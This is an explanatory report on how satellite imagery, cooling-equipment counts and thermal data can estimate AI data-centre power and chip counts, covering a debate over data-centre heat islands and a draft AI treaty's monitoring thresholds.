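Inspecting a satellite in orbit is close to impossible. Some military satellites can approach others and photograph them, but they can't see which chips are inside, and the owner may mistake a close approach for the start of an attack. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit but gives no one the right to check satellites for them. Its only inspection clause covers bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Inspectors would have to count the chips before launch, at the factory or the launch site.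 The US government could legally require SpaceX to allow this, but a rival government would need an agreement that let its own inspectors in.

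## Estimating compute from cooling equipment in satellite images

For data centres on land, cooling equipment is the most useful thing to measure from above. Epoch AI counts fans and cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity a site's computers can use, and then how many chips that electricity could run. "If you want to estimate power, cooling is pretty useful," Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

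### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and only rarely from scanning images. It then looks for the exact location. When the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, the researchers knew only that some of them were in Madison County. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found several large buildings, and recognised them because they looked like an Amazon data centre already identified in Indiana. The team also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio.

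From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of box-shaped backup generators, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

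Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres across, which is enough to see when a developer clears land or puts on a roof. Counting the small fans on a chiller requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Companies sell such images, and a recent one can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars.

### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first has to identify the type of cooling equipment in the image. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones. The analyst then counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans' width and each unit's floor area.

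To turn these measurements into a cooling capacity, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products and fitted a regression. This is a formula for how much heat a unit can typically remove, given its visible features. Chillers and cooling towers have separate formulas. The rest is simple arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

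Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that cooling equipment removes from power supplies and lighting. It is above 1 but below the peak PUE. Suppose a building has 60 chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat, with a cooling overhead of 1.1 and a peak PUE of 1.4. The chillers can remove 120 MW in total. Dividing that by the cooling overhead gives about 109 MW of IT power, and multiplying the IT power by the peak PUE gives about 153 MW that the building can draw.

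### Seven towers in Omaha

At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model's estimate of their total capacity was 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document let the team check this. It gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons (547,000 litres) of water a minute. Engineers usually count 3 gallons a minute as one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

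144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. But the permit only confirms the towers' nominal cooling capacity, which can be much more than the heat the computers produce. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, 210.5 MW of cooling would imply about 190 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 MW for each building.

The entry gives no reason for the gap. Google may have installed spare towers so that it can shut some down for maintenance. The water may also cool by less in the towers than the standard conversion assumes (about 5.6 °C), in which case the same flow carries less heat. Someone with only the image and the formula would have estimated more than twice the IT power that Epoch AI now lists for the building.

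### From megawatts to chips

The next step is to divide the IT power among the chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, the two together come to 1.74. Each building at Stargate Abilene has 103 MW of IT power, and a GB200 rack's GPUs are rated at 1,200 W each, so one building could run

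103,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) = about 49,000 GPUs.

Epoch AI then converts the chips into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The last figure is the H100's top speed with 8-bit numbers. Each of Abilene's GPUs counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the building would have roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 127,000 that Epoch AI lists.

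Oracle and Crusoe have said a lot about Abilene, but most owners don't disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI infers the type from who owns the site and when it opened. It keeps a separate estimate of which chips each company has bought, and assumes chips take about three months to go from sale to use. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data centre that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

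The choice of chip makes a big difference, as Epoch AI's figures for Omaha show. The last two buildings in the table are projections.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 |

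The third building has nearly three times the computing capacity of the first for the same electrical power, because its chips are newer. If Google replaced the chips in the first building and kept the power the same, the cooling equipment outside might not change.

### How far off the estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the unit. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with a reference value from another source, such as the number of chips on the site, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

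Those figures make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same reference data after finding larger errors. A further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. So if the estimate is 100 MW, there is a four-in-five chance that the real figure is between about 71 and 140 MW. That is accurate enough to rank the world's largest data centres, but not to prove that a site declared at 100 MW really has 130 MW.

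Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI got 1.5 GW when it applied its cooling tower formula to a building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The team realised this was too much for a building of that size, and later learned that the equipment was air-cooled. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the first building at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original result.

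The mistake is understandable, because Fairwater's fans are even wider than those on Omaha's towers. According to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*, Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) wide. But a fan that blows air over dry pipes removes far less heat than one in a cooling tower. If air passes through a 5.5-metre fan at 10 metres a second and warms by 10 °C, it removes about 3 MW. The model assigns 15 MW to a tower fan of the same width.

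Fairwater remained hard to estimate even after this. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) estimated each building's total power at around a gigawatt, but described this as more speculative than its other estimates. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the current figure for the first building implies a total of 440 to 520 MW, about half as much.

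Epoch AI's model doesn't work on standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) buildings, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. This is a serious gap, since one such building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips, and Amazon owns the largest AI campus now operating. Epoch AI expects this building design to become less practical as racks get denser.

### Six estimates for one Abilene building

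Epoch AI tries not to rely on cooling equipment alone. For Abilene, it had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, or 1.1 to 1.5 GW across all eight buildings. The sources included direct reports of the site's capacity and Epoch AI's own cooling and chip models. The team judged 147 MW per building the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

Permits are often the best of these other sources. American data centres usually need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application may list every generator and include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity gives a second estimate of the site's power. This works less well at the largest AI campuses, where backup capacity is increasingly well below peak demand.

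In September 2026, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This matches Epoch AI's figure for IT power, but the match doesn't independently confirm the cooling model because Crusoe had already reported 103 MW per building.

Epoch AI had more trouble working out when the buildings started running. In March 2026 the third and fourth buildings looked complete from above, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Epoch AI had estimated that they would be operating by 1 April. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI moved its date for the third and fourth buildings to late May, and its date for the last two from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

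According to the changelog, Epoch AI also corrected its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site after an industry expert told it that five of the data centres it had counted, and a large tent, did not hold the AI chips it had assumed. Removing them cut the site's projected capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Cooling equipment looks the same on ordinary and AI data centres, so finding the mistake took somebody with inside knowledge.

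### Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia

American sites are easier to study because permits are public and executives talk openly about them. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia region, is a harder test. Cottier and Bye (2026) relied mainly on the cooling model to study it in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have very few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. This left four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling equipment. The model's estimate of their total IT power was 286 MW.

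The images also showed signs that some of the equipment was running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another several fans had coloured "ghosts". Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each one. Cottier and Bye judged that three of the four buildings were operating, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW of IT power for them.

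Cottier and Bye estimated the computing capacity from Huawei's chip sales, assuming that four months passed between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate would mean that by August 2026 Horinger had used 11% of all the 910C chips sold up to four months earlier, which Cottier and Bye consider plausible.

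SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, has less than six times as much IT power as the three operating buildings at Horinger, but about 14 times as much computing. Someone who compared only the cooling equipment would therefore greatly underestimate the American lead. Each 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 has two and a half times the performance of an H100.

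### How much of the world's AI compute is on the map

Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By 16 September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of delivered capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

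In late November, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. The ten sites added since September had raised coverage by only about two percentage points, probably because the world's total was also growing and the database already included most of the largest sites.

The 46% measures what Epoch AI, a small research group, has catalogued, not the limit of what satellites can find. Epoch AI leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and prioritises the largest sites, although it acknowledges that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. A government with more analysts and its own satellites could presumably find many of the missing sites.

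Coverage is weakest in China, where a rival government would most want it. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that displays Epoch AI's data. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to a lack of Chinese data centres. The cooling model can work in China once researchers have found a site, as it did at Horinger, but sites are harder to find there because researchers have fewer permits and local news stories to start from.

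### Checking announcements in Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists, which has long used satellite images to study nuclear weapons, tested how well such images work for studying data centres. Its study covers one site under construction and one already running.

The site under construction was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre with 20 halls. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil, which supported the claim. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but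 the images from May and June also show a building at a much earlier stage than Khazna had announced.

Khazna originally promised the data centre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. Someone with free satellite images could have seen that the original date was unrealistic before it passed.

The running site was Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis. The analyst identified three substations. The local utility had published the capacities of two, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, and the utility's plans confirmed this.

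The cooling equipment was less informative. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW. The published figure of 300 MW falls within that range, but so would a figure 50% higher. The study's author had also helped Epoch AI label its satellite images, so the agreement is not an independent test of the method.

The clearest success at Memphis came from counting gas turbines. According to the study, xAI had permits for 15, but photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extras. A satellite image from that October showed 12, within the 15 that the authorities had by then approved permanently. Counting was enough to check compliance because the permit limited the number of turbines, which stood in the open. Checking a limit on computing would have required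 estimating the cooling capacity, the IT power and the type of chip, with an error at each step.

### Searching without an address

In all these cases, the analysts knew roughly where to look. A monitor searching for an undeclared facility might have to check every large building in a country, which would take far too long by hand.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier in 2025 to identify data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

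The result suggests that a computer can do much of the searching for large sites, but it doesn't establish the exact size below which detection fails. The sample included no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that range, or a little above it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

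A national search also depends on the number of false alarms. If a classifier checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to rule out. They could discard many by looking for generators and a substation, but some factories have those too. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection mostly conceptual for now, because it would need many training images and data centres are hard to tell from other industrial buildings.

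### What Heim and Pilz doubted

In late 2024, a year before Epoch AI launched its database, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images would be of limited use for tracking computing power. They said it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a data centre has, what type they are, or how much power they use.

The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can still verify construction and visible equipment, and give a rough idea of a site's capacity. It agreed that ordinary satellite images can't show the chips. Images taken during construction may help a little, because the foundations can reveal how many rows of racks the developer has planned.

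Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power capacity. Epoch AI's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, which is accurate enough for a monitor who only wants to know whether a site has 20 MW or 200 MW. But Heim and Pilz were right that capacity is not the same as use. Epoch AI says its sites' average draw is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, and an ordinary photograph can show that a fan is turning but not how heavily the chips are being used. Infrared images might show more.

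Their doubts about chips have also held up. Epoch AI can estimate the number of chips only because it has separate information about who bought which chips, and that information is worst for owners who don't want to share it. Even a perfect estimate of the hardware may not reveal which company is using it, since AI developers often rent computing under secret contracts.

The two sides disagree less about finding unknown sites. The Federation of American Scientists itself says that satellite images are not well suited to identifying data centres from scratch, partly because many of the buildings look generic. It recommends using images alongside other methods in future AI agreements. It points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has its own team of satellite analysts for checking nuclear sites, though the agency also sends inspectors into them.

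## Thermal images and the dispute over data centre heat islands

An ordinary satellite photograph can show that a data centre has 60 chillers, but not how hard they are running. A thermal camera might show this, because chillers get warm when they run. Wasil and colleagues include thermal images among the ways a government could check compliance with an AI agreement. In March 2026 a team led from the University of Cambridge argued from satellite temperature data that data centres warm the land for kilometres around them. If that were true, monitors could spot working data centres in free, coarse data that cover the whole world.

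### What a thermal sensor detects

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a hotter surface gives off more. A thermal sensor measures this radiation, and software converts the measurement into a temperature. The sensors use wavelengths that pass easily through air so that they can detect radiation from the ground, which also means they detect almost nothing from warm air.

Nearly all of a data centre's heat leaves in warm air or water vapour. Suppose a chiller sheds 2 MW of heat, covers 30 square metres and has a top 15 °C hotter than the ground around it. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the top radiates only about 3 kW more than the same area of ground, less than 0.2% of that heat. A thermal sensor detects the metal that the exhaust has warmed but not the exhaust itself.

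Cooling towers are harder to interpret. On a dry desert afternoon at 40 °C, the damp air leaving a tower may be only about 30 °C, so a tower that is shedding many megawatts of heat can look cooler than the ground beside it. An analyst first needs an ordinary photograph to identify the equipment in the thermal image.

Weather and sunlight also affect thermal readings. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026), a dataset for studying hot cities, reports that cloud makes a pixel read colder than the ground below. In daytime the sun heats roofs, roads and fields by different amounts. Defourny (2025), in *Land Cover Types Drive the Surface Temperature*, found that built-up surfaces were about 9 °C hotter than a city's average and broadleaf trees about 7 °C cooler, a difference of about 16 °C that has nothing to do with machinery. The difference shrinks at night, when a warm chiller should stand out better,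 but Defourny notes that good night-time observations are scarce.

### Pixels from 3.5 metres to 500

The British company SatVu sells thermal images with pixels 3.5 metres wide. The American government's Landsat satellites, whose data are free, measure temperature in pixels 100 metres wide. Landsat products often come on a 30-metre grid, but *HeatCast* (2026), a temperature dataset for 124 American cities, confirms that its underlying thermal measurements were made at 100 metres. Many climate studies use MODIS, a NASA instrument whose temperature pixels are about a kilometre wide, and some convert its data to a finer grid.

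Satellite instruments with coarser resolution pass over the same place more often. According to *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025), Landsat 9 returns to a place every 16 days, while MODIS on the Terra satellite passes at about 10:30 every morning and every night.

A pixel's temperature is roughly the average of everything in it, so a small hot object doesn't show up in a large pixel. The table gives the effect of the chiller described above, and of 60 such chillers placed close together, which together could cool about 109 MW of computers.

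| Data | Pixel width | Rise from one chiller | Rise from 60 chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatVu | 3.5 m | 10–15 °C | 10–15 °C |
| Landsat | 100 m | 0.05 °C | 2.7 °C |
| MODIS on a fine grid | 500 m | 0.002 °C | 0.1 °C |

SatVu's camera could pick out each chiller. Landsat might detect the yard as a whole if all 60 chillers fell in one pixel, but replacing a few trees with concrete could produce the same reading. On the 500-metre grid, the heat from a large data centre's equipment would be indistinguishable from ordinary temperature differences between fields.

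### The bitcoin mine at Rockdale

In December 2025 SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining company's data centre at Rockdale, Texas. Chillers, transformers and electrical yards are distinguishable in the image, and SatVu says it clearly shows which parts of the site are active. SatVu proposes that grid operators and analysts use such images to see when a new building starts operating and how energy use shifts across a campus.

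SatVu did not name the site, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* suggests that it is Riot Platforms' 700 MW mine in Rockdale. Although SatVu described the activity as "near-real-time", the image was probably about two years old, because the only satellite that could have taken it, HotSat-1, failed in December 2023.

The company has since replaced it with HotSat-2, which began commercial operations in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reports that the first images from a third satellite came out in December.

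SatVu has an obvious interest in promoting its images, but its claim that they distinguish working equipment from idle equipment is plausible, since a running chiller is many degrees hotter than a stopped one. SatVu's release does not show that the images can be used to estimate load, because it includes no power figure for Rockdale and no comparison with the site's electricity meters.

Fan speed is one reason to expect difficulty in estimating a chiller's load from its surface temperature. A chiller that sheds 2 MW might warm the air passing through it by 10 °C. If its load falls to 1 MW and the fans keep their speed, the exhaust is only 5 °C warmer than the intake air. But the controls can instead halve the airflow, which keeps the difference at 10 °C and the metal around the fans about as hot. The same surface temperature can then go with loads that differ by a factor of two.

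Counting the warm cooling units in a thermal image is not a reliable way to estimate a data centre's load. Slow fans use far less power than fast ones, so operators often run all their units at low speed instead of switching half of them off. A site at half load could therefore have every chiller warm.

A proper test would compare many thermal images of one site with its metered power. Bitcoin mines would suit this well, because some in Texas shut down for hours when electricity is expensive.

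### Two degrees at 8,472 sites

In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) used much coarser data to study whether data centres warm the land around them, as cities do. From a database of more than 11,000 data centres, they kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas to limit the effect of other activities on the temperature. They took MODIS surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 on a 500-metre grid, averaged them by month, and removed seasonal cycles and outliers.

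For each site, they compared the temperature in a given month with the average of the k months before:

Δ = T₀ − (T₋₁ + T₋₂ + … + T₋ₖ) ÷ k

T₀ is the surface temperature in the month the data centre opened, T₋₁ is the temperature a month earlier, and so on. With k set to 60, or five years, the average rise was 2.07 °C, and rises at individual sites ranged from 0.3 °C to 9.1 °C. The team repeated the calculation for rings of land around each site and found a rise of 1 °C as far out as 4.5 kilometres and some effect up to 10 kilometres. About 343 million people live within that distance.

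The paper also points to three regions with many data centres and unusual warming: the Bajío in Mexico, Aragón in Spain and the area around Teresina in Brazil.

*Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in Fortune that the effect reached hundreds of millions of people, but also mentioned critics who blamed construction. CP24's *scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centres* (2026) said the researchers had filtered out global warming trends and "other influences". The researchers' paper describes no step that would remove the influence of the building itself, and it has no comparison sites, such as fields that were never built on or fields that became warehouse sites.

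### Roofs and car parks

The best-known criticism came from the blogger Andy Masley, who pointed out that the satellite measured the temperature of surfaces, not of the air around people. On a sunny day, asphalt can be too hot to touch while the air above it is only warm. A 2 °C rise in a town's air temperature would drastically change its climate, but a new car park can raise the average surface temperature by the same amount.

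Masley estimates that roofs and paving are at least 20 °C hotter than grass in sunshine. A 500-metre pixel covers 250,000 square metres. With a 20 °C difference, building or paving over a tenth of that area raises the pixel's average surface temperature by 2 °C, even if the rest of the land gets no warmer. Covering 45% this way raises it by 9 °C, close to the paper's most extreme case.

Warming further from the data centres could come from other construction. Developers put data centres near roads and power lines, which also attract warehouses and factories. The Bajío received $37.6 billion of foreign investment between 2004 and 2019, nearly two-thirds of it for manufacturing. Masley argues that car plants changed far more of the region's land than data centres did. In Aragón, one cluster of solar farms covers 650 hectares.

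Judge, writing for the Uptime Institute, reaches the same conclusion. The paper calls its sites "AI hyperscalers", but most were ordinary data centres of 10 to 20 MW that opened before the AI boom. Operators fill such buildings with servers over months or years, so their heat should build up slowly, but the paper found an abrupt jump. Judge thinks the concrete roofs and car parks are enough to explain the whole rise.

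### A heat budget

The critics' case against waste heat doesn't depend on knowing what the roofs are made of. A surface that is warmer than usual loses more heat to the air and sky. Masley puts the extra loss at 10 to 15 watts per square metre for each degree, in a light breeze. A circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres covers 64 square kilometres, so keeping all of it 1 °C warmer takes at least

64,000,000 × 10 = 640 MW.

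A 15 MW data centre gives off about a fortieth of that. The calculation also assumes that all of its heat goes into the ground, which is far too generous. Masley thinks 2% to 5% is more realistic in daytime, because warm air rises and blows away. Even at 5%, the site would have to give off nearly 13 GW, more than ten times as much as Stargate Abilene.

The heat could instead warm the air, which would then keep the ground from cooling. The formula used earlier for gigawatt campuses gives a warming of about 0.005 °C if 15 MW mixes into the lowest 100 metres of air over a square 9 kilometres wide, with an 11-kilometre-an-hour wind. This is consistent with the measurements in Phoenix, where cars with sensors detected warmer air only within about 500 metres of much larger sites.

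Waste heat is also too weak to explain the 2 °C jump at the data centres themselves. Spread over one 500-metre pixel, 15 MW is 60 watts per square metre. If 5% of that reached the ground, the ground would warm by at most 0.3 °C. Midday summer sunshine delivers up to about 1,000 watts per square metre, so even a small change in how much of it a surface reflects can affect the ground's temperature more than the servers' heat does.

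### Twelve data centres near Tokyo

In November 2026 *Environmental Research Letters* published a study that included control sites, which the Cambridge paper lacked. Harper (2026) describes the study for the journal's publisher in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. Jiawei Jing and colleagues used 13 years of thermal satellite images to compare 12 data centres near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025, with control sites by day and by night.

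At night, when sunlight can't distort the result, Jing and colleagues found almost no temperature change directly over the data centres. Across clusters several kilometres wide, the ground warmed by less than 0.3 °C. They calculated that warming on the scale of the earlier claim would take 6 to 43 times as much heat as the facilities can release. Jing works for a development corporation, which may have an interest in the answer, but this heat calculation leads to much the same conclusion without satellite data.

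The daytime result is also a problem for the critics. After a data centre opened, the ground was 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day, because the modern roofs reflected more sunlight than the crops and open fields they replaced. Masley had already heard from people in the building trade that a finished roof is often cooler than a construction site, and withdrew that part of the explanation. New buildings can evidently raise or lower the reading, depending on the roof, the paving and what was there before.

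This leaves the sudden jump the Cambridge team reported without a good explanation, and Masley calls it "a deep mystery". The team's averages suggest that it comes at least partly from how the data were processed. A site due to open within a year has usually lost its grass already and has much of its building in place. If construction caused the warming, the rise should therefore be clearly smaller when measured against the previous 12 months than against the previous ten years. The two averages were nearly the same, at 2.03 °C and 2.12 °C respectively.

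The minimum of 0.3 °C is also strange. Weather alone can make a month a degree or two hotter or colder than usual, so among thousands of sites, some should have been cooler in the month they opened. The result is even harder to explain if the database's opening dates are inaccurate, as Masley suspects, because errors of a few months would make a sudden rise in temperature look gradual, whether roofs or servers had caused it.

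The largest new sites may still warm their surroundings. The Cambridge data end in 2024, before any campus reached a gigawatt. At its peak, Abilene gives off about 1.2 GW of heat, which by the air formula would warm the same 9-kilometre square by roughly 0.4 °C on a night with a light wind. Judge also expects waste heat to matter more as sites grow and add their own gas turbines.

Dense clusters of smaller sites are another possible exception. Slough, west of London, has one of Europe's largest clusters, and residents complained during the heatwave of June 2026 that it was creating hotspots above 36 °C. The UK set a June record of 37.7 °C that month, so 36 °C in Slough is by itself weak evidence that the data centres were responsible. Researchers have since said that residents are probably feeling the data centres' heat, according to CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town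 outside London?* Separating that heat from the warmth of an ordinary built-up town would require upwind and downwind measurements like those made in Phoenix.

### Checking whether a known site is running

Sharp thermal images are most useful for a site that monitors have already found. In spring 2026 Epoch AI dated the start of operations at two Abilene buildings nearly two months too early, partly because the buildings looked finished from above. Warm chillers would have been better evidence of operation than a complete roof. An inspector could also look for warm chillers at a building its owner had declared empty, and repeat the check at night, when ordinary cameras show little. A single image is less reliable than repeated ones, because a building can be idle for an hour or a week, and its operators may test the chillers before any servers arrive.

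An analyst can't tell from a warm chiller what the computers are doing. The Rockdale bitcoin mine's 700 MW is not far below the 824 MW of computing at Abilene, so an analyst who knew only the heat might rank the two sites close together. But bitcoin machines contain chips that can do only one kind of calculation and are useless for training AI, so the mine adds nothing to the world's AI compute. Even at a site that certainly does AI work, the heat is the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions.

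Coarse temperature data can't even show whether a typical data centre is running. Under the generous assumptions above, doubling the computing power of a 15 MW site with the same kind of chips would raise the reading for its 500-metre pixel by at most 0.3 °C. Ploughing up a hectare or two of grass in the same pixel could change the reading by as much.

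## Proposed AI agreements and the smallest facility that can be found

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the strictest of the proposed AI agreements. This draft treaty, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s and their servers give off about 20 kW of heat. Joshua Clymer's satellite classifier worked for facilities above 10 MW, which is about 500 times as much.

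### Why the limit is 16 chips

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require international approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters deliberately set the ban below that level because better training methods will produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

The limit on unmonitored chips follows from these thresholds. Sixteen H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴. The rule would affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters call their numbers best guesses and say the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

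The treaty would count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers can exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on one job. Ordinary internet connections are slower than 25 gigabits a second, but Google DeepMind has already trained a model across four regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The treaty would cover that kind of training only through the third condition, which is hard to check from outside.

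### Declarations and inspections

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and bring them into facilities declared to a new international body. It would register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and update the register every 90 days. Moving any of them would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

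Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Clusters below about 1,000 H100s would move into shared buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. This would keep the number of buildings low enough for inspectors to watch all of them continuously, and make the chips easier to switch off if a country breaks the agreement.

The drafters expect clusters above 10,000 H100s to be monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow about two years for the smallest clusters, which seems to conflict with the 120-day deadline in the treaty's text.

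A country that suspects a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Under the draft agreement, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by giving both countries all the data the international body collects and letting each gather its own intelligence.

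### From cooling towers to a shipping container

With only 20 challenge inspections a year, monitors need good evidence of which sites to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how much of that evidence cooling equipment provides as sites get smaller, assuming roughly 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, they expect a facility to use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers would need a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual enough to deserve a closer look.

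At 1,000 H100-equivalents, manufacturers' standard designs instead use air-cooled chillers, like those at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices. At 100, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units of a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings. An aircraft or drone would get a sharper picture than a satellite, but the picture would still show equipment that many other buildings have.

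The table lists these sizes, the draft treaty's rating of satellite and aerial images, and the time a cluster would need to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Heat | Cooling equipment | Satellite and aerial images | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Very useful | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Same as a hospital's | Somewhat useful | 12 days |
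| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | No use | 4 months |
| 16 | 16–20 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | No use | 2 years |

A site that looks like a hospital from above could therefore complete a banned training run in under two weeks, and one that fits in a container could do it in four months. Searching for heat and cooling equipment would miss many of the sites that could break this treaty.

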